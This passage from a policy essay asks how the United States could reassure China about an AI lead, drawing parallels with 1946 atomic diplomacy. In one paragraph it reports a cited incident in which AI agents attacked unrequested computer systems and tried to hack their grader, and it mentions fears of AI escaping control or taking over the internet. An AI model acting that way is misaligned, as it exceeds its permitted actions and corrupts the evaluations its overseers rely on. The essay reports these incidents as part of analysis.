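On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that a closed American model had reached the same benchmark score 93 days earlier. The gap is wider in hacking. Barry measured it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months for an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The American government's testing centre (CAISI) judged the same model significantly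 less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American ones. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders could test, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

A short lead should make trust easier, because the rival does not have to rely on the leader's goodwill for long. Stalin responded to a four-year lead by working to end it, and Chinese leaders might do the same. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans build very capable AI first, while it learned what it could through espionage and concentrated on putting the technology to use. Attacking American laboratories would then undermine Beijing's own strategy.

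But the value of a month's lead depends on how fast AI is improving. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an outside evaluator with access to the company's internal data, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a three-month lead covers as much progress as a six-month lead did before. If AI speeds up AI research further, a rival three months behind might conclude that it will never catch up and can't risk waiting as Stalin did.

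A short lead also leaves the leader less room for concessions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If Truman had stopped making bombs in 1946, the United States would still have had its existing bombs and a lead of several years in the factories for making them. The talks on the Baruch Plan lasted almost two years, and an American halt in AI of that length would be nearly four times as long as the estimated lead.

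China's nuclear weapons make it easier for China to trust the United States, since misjudging American intentions would not leave it defenceless. If Fearon is right that AI will not overcome such weapons, this will remain true. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes how AI could threaten them, for instance by finding submarines from the tiny changes they cause in water temperature. AI could also help to hide submarines by guiding underwater drones that imitate them. Rehman expects any advantage in this contest to be short-lived and hard to judge at the time. He advises American officials to tone down their talk of AI wonder weapons. Such boasts are as easy to make as promises of good behaviour, but a rival that doubts the promises may still have to prepare for the weapons.

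### Private builders and a threshold that is hard to see

No company has a monopoly even within the United States. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index, and that a Google model had tied with another Anthropic model. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use very capable AI built by an American company. That doubt could make them fear the American government less. But they would also have to judge the intentions of several chief executives, who cannot sign treaties and are under commercial pressure not to fall behind one another.

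Rehman thinks a rival would also struggle to tell when superintelligence had arrived. In 1949 air filters on an American aircraft picked up debris from the Soviet test within five days, and even then some officials in Washington did not want to believe it. He expects no equivalent of those filters for AI, and thinks people may recognise superintelligence only gradually. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard this is even with access to a developer's private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If Anthropic and METR can disagree about this, a foreign intelligence service will often have to guess.

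In one respect, outsiders know more about AI than Stalin's spies could tell him about the American atomic program, because anyone can pay to use the leading public models and measure what they do. They are least certain about unreleased models, which matter most to a worried rival.

AI's many civilian uses make limits harder to verify. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in their AI Frontiers article, argue that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium, which a government can keep from others. Computing power comes closest, because a handful of companies dominate advanced chipmaking, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of chips into China. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often the same. Inspectors checking military AI would therefore see the economic secrets of civilian AI. The Acheson–Lilienthal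 consultants faced a similar problem, since reactor fuel and bomb material went through mostly the same plants. They could propose handing all the plants to an international body partly because hardly anyone yet depended on nuclear energy, whereas far more businesses now depend on data centres.

Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system might act against its owner's wishes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident that year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

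An AI system that escaped its makers would not be bound by their promises, so even complete confidence in the American president would not reassure a rival. This shared danger gives both countries a reason to cooperate that Truman and Stalin did not have, but it also makes interfering with each other's systems riskier. Rehman warns that feeding false data to an advanced system could damage the safeguards that keep it under control. He suggests that nuclear powers might eventually agree not to tamper with AI connected to each other's nuclear forces.

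### A company's limits and its government's powers

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a developer's promises may reveal little about what its government will do. Anthropic wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

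According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

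A Chinese analyst who believed every word of Anthropic's policy on weapons would still have to ask whether the company could enforce it, and whether the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. The US government's refusal to accept Anthropic's limits does nothing to reassure Beijing, because a government that planned to use AI in the ways Anthropic wanted to rule out would have refused too. The refusal does not prove that it had such plans, since governments often object to a contractor telling the armed forces what they may do. The limit on surveillance, as Anthropic framed it, protected Americans, so a foreign government would have gained nothing from it even if the Pentagon had agreed.

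The case could become more reassuring if the courts eventually upheld a developer's right to refuse certain military work. A future president who wanted to use AI aggressively would then need the cooperation of people outside the government. In the 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs away from the officers who would have dropped them, but both the commission and the officers answered to Truman. With the courts divided, a rival can't count on such a ruling. The majority also gives the rival a new worry by treating the company as a risk because it might interfere with a system the armed forces rely on.

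### The restraint of 2026 as a signal

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

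Forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought it much less substantial. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in their model it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they suspect the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research would continue during the six weeks. Six weeks is 45 per cent of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured, but a delay of two or three days is only about 3 per cent of it.

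Another of Anthropic's measures is less conspicuous but could matter more. As an experiment, the company agreed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they show why a rival should consider how much progress a pause prevents as well as how long it lasts.

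The delay was weak as a costly signal, because an aggressive holder would also have had good reasons to delay. A company that wanted to dominate the world would also want its AI to obey, so it would value better alignment. Better security would make it harder for China to steal the model, which an aggressive American government would want even more than a benevolent one. Amodei (2026) writes in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and supports keeping export controls on China. He was mostly addressing American lawmakers and other companies, and the delay may well have given them some evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, but it gave Beijing very little evidence that it could safely live with the American lead.

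Even people close to the industry could not be sure that Anthropic's apparent pause was real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might just have finished a round of pretraining and moved to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another answered that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed to steps that require a greater sacrifice, including moving many researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already noted in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He also thought the comparison with banks failed, because bank supervisors are backed by the government's power to punish.

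Mueller's advice on reassurance suggests that Beijing would be harder to persuade than Karpf. Mueller writes that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences can nearly always find some action or remark that confirms their suspicions. He expects that racing hard would make reassurance more difficult, but doubts that restraint would improve opinion as much as racing would harm it.

Lifland's group would go much further than Anthropic. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If Beijing seemed determined to race anyway, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. A long pause would be a far better signal than six weeks without pretraining, because it would put the American lead at risk. But it could also backfire, as Byrnes's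 approach to Moscow did in late 1945, by persuading the rival that firmness worked.

Openness is another possible signal, but a developer's wish to keep information from competitors can limit it. For its November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and to list important evidence it could not discuss, so readers could tell how much they were taking on trust.

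Redactions had mattered much less in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and apart from a few exceptions marked in the text, they withheld nothing important to the conclusions. But that report was about AI agents going rogue inside the companies, whereas the November assessment was about how quickly AI was speeding up research. The difference may reflect the subject more than any growth in secrecy, since evidence of how a company is getting ahead often shows others how to do the same.

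The Acheson committee had the same difficulty in 1946, when it estimated that its first disclosures might save a rival up to a year. The Americans could at least have revealed how many bombs they had without explaining how to build one. An AI company has no equally simple number to disclose. Evaluators can partly solve this by seeing the evidence and publishing only a verdict, but the Chinese government would have to trust them, and it had no part in choosing METR.

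### Assurances a leader could offer

A rival needs to know whether the holder will attack, whether it will use its lead to extract concessions, and whether its successors will be as restrained. Current proposals differ in which of these questions they address.

Verification would mostly reassure a rival about attack. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed their agreement for governments that do not trust each other. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce this, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners used them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the agreement would allow.

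Like the Acheson–Lilienthal report, this changes what counts as a violation. Inspectors would not have to work out what a company meant to do with thousands of hidden chips, because hiding them would already be illegal. If the system worked, each government could see that the other was not secretly building the AI it feared, but would learn nothing about how the other meant to use the AI it already had. A later government could expel the inspectors, but that would give its rivals some warning.

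The history offers more hope for other kinds of monitoring than for inspectors. Gromyko would not let foreigners live in the Soviet Union to watch its plants, but the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limits that satellites could check. Satellites can find large data centres but can't show what the chips inside are computing. Better methods also let developers achieve more with the same amount of computing, so Scher and colleagues would ban some research as well, and enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The consultants of 1946 expected Americans to find such questioning of scientists obnoxious. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they accept that it could leak sensitive information and that the political will does not exist. No rivals have yet tried to monitor each other's chips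 on this scale.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a less ambitious step, a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or marks that others could check. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. This might help a rival count AI-enabled weapons, but it would help less with a civilian system capable of designing new ones.

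Shared control is the most direct answer to the fear of leverage, since a country cannot easily threaten others with something it needs their consent to use. Scher and colleagues would put their agreement under an executive council with the United States and China as its first members. The United States could not outvote China there in the way it could outvote the Soviet Union in 1946. But a council of two can deadlock, and other countries might dislike being subject to it. Mueller mentions a group of allies without China, which might still reassure Beijing if Chinese leaders thought the allies would moderate American policy. Britain had a say over the American bomb under the Quebec Agreement but lost it, and Congress had never been a party to that agreement. Shared control would therefore need a firmer legal basis to reassure a rival about future governments. Nobody has tested whether two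 rivals could jointly run a powerful AI system, or whether the companies that built it would cooperate.

Staged mutual limits would help ease the fear of successors. If each side gives up a little at a time, a new government that abandons the agreement can take only limited advantage of the other. A cap on further progress would also restrict the leverage a leader could gain. Baruch's stages did not offer this protection against a broken promise, because the Americans would have made their main sacrifice last.

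Equal steps are hard to define when the two sides start from different positions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. If both countries halved what they have, the United States would still have about seven times as much as China. If both accepted a ceiling at China's present level, the United States would give up roughly 86 per cent of its computing power and China none. Beijing could object that the first plan preserves American dominance, and Washington could call the second a surrender. A shared waiting period before new models help with research might be easier to agree on, because it would slow both sides without requiring them to settle how many chips each should have. But it would apply to work inside companies, and no one has shown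 that a foreign government could check compliance.

Sharing benefits would give a rival something to lose from a conflict. This would be easier with AI than with atomic energy in 1946, since a leader could share new medicines, for example, without handing over the system that discovered them. The scientific information offered in the Baruch Plan was worth less to Moscow because spies had already supplied much of it. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well, and when neither gains much by backing out. But benefits that the leader can cut off also give it leverage. If China relied on American AI for its hospitals, it might fear an attack less but worry more that a trade dispute or a new president would end its access. It might feel safer with technology it could keep using after a quarrel, but the United States would be most reluctant to share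 that kind.

A leader can also reassure a rival by leaving itself open to retaliation. The rival then doesn't have to believe in anyone's good intentions, and the reassurance applies to the next president as much as to the present one. This makes it the best available answer to the questions about attack and successors. It works less well against leverage, where the leader uses its advantage to win concessions, because a threat to destroy American cities over tariffs is hard to believe. Truman never offered the Soviet Union this kind of reassurance, and the Red Army's position in Europe was only a partial substitute. The two countries came closest in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences after both had built arsenals that could survive an attack.

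It is unknown whether data centres could serve the same purpose. Mueller lists deliberately leaving American AI facilities vulnerable as one possible way to reassure China, but he sees serious obstacles. The facilities are numerous, many duplicate one another, and they belong to private companies that would have to accept the risk. A rival would also have to believe that it could do enough damage to make the United States behave. The same vulnerability might tempt the rival to attack, since, as Mueller points out, a country can't be both as safe as possible from attack and as exposed as possible to punishment. Leaving China's nuclear deterrent intact would be simpler than leaving data centres exposed, though a future American government could still try to undermine it.

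Washington and Beijing have begun on something much smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for steps to set it up. A hotline would not resolve a rival's doubts about American intentions, but it could help if a system escaped its makers' control, a danger that the negotiators of 1946 did not have to consider. Governments may also find accidents easier to discuss than the research methods that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. It is still unclear whether either government would report a serious accident quickly, since a report might reveal how far its developers had got.
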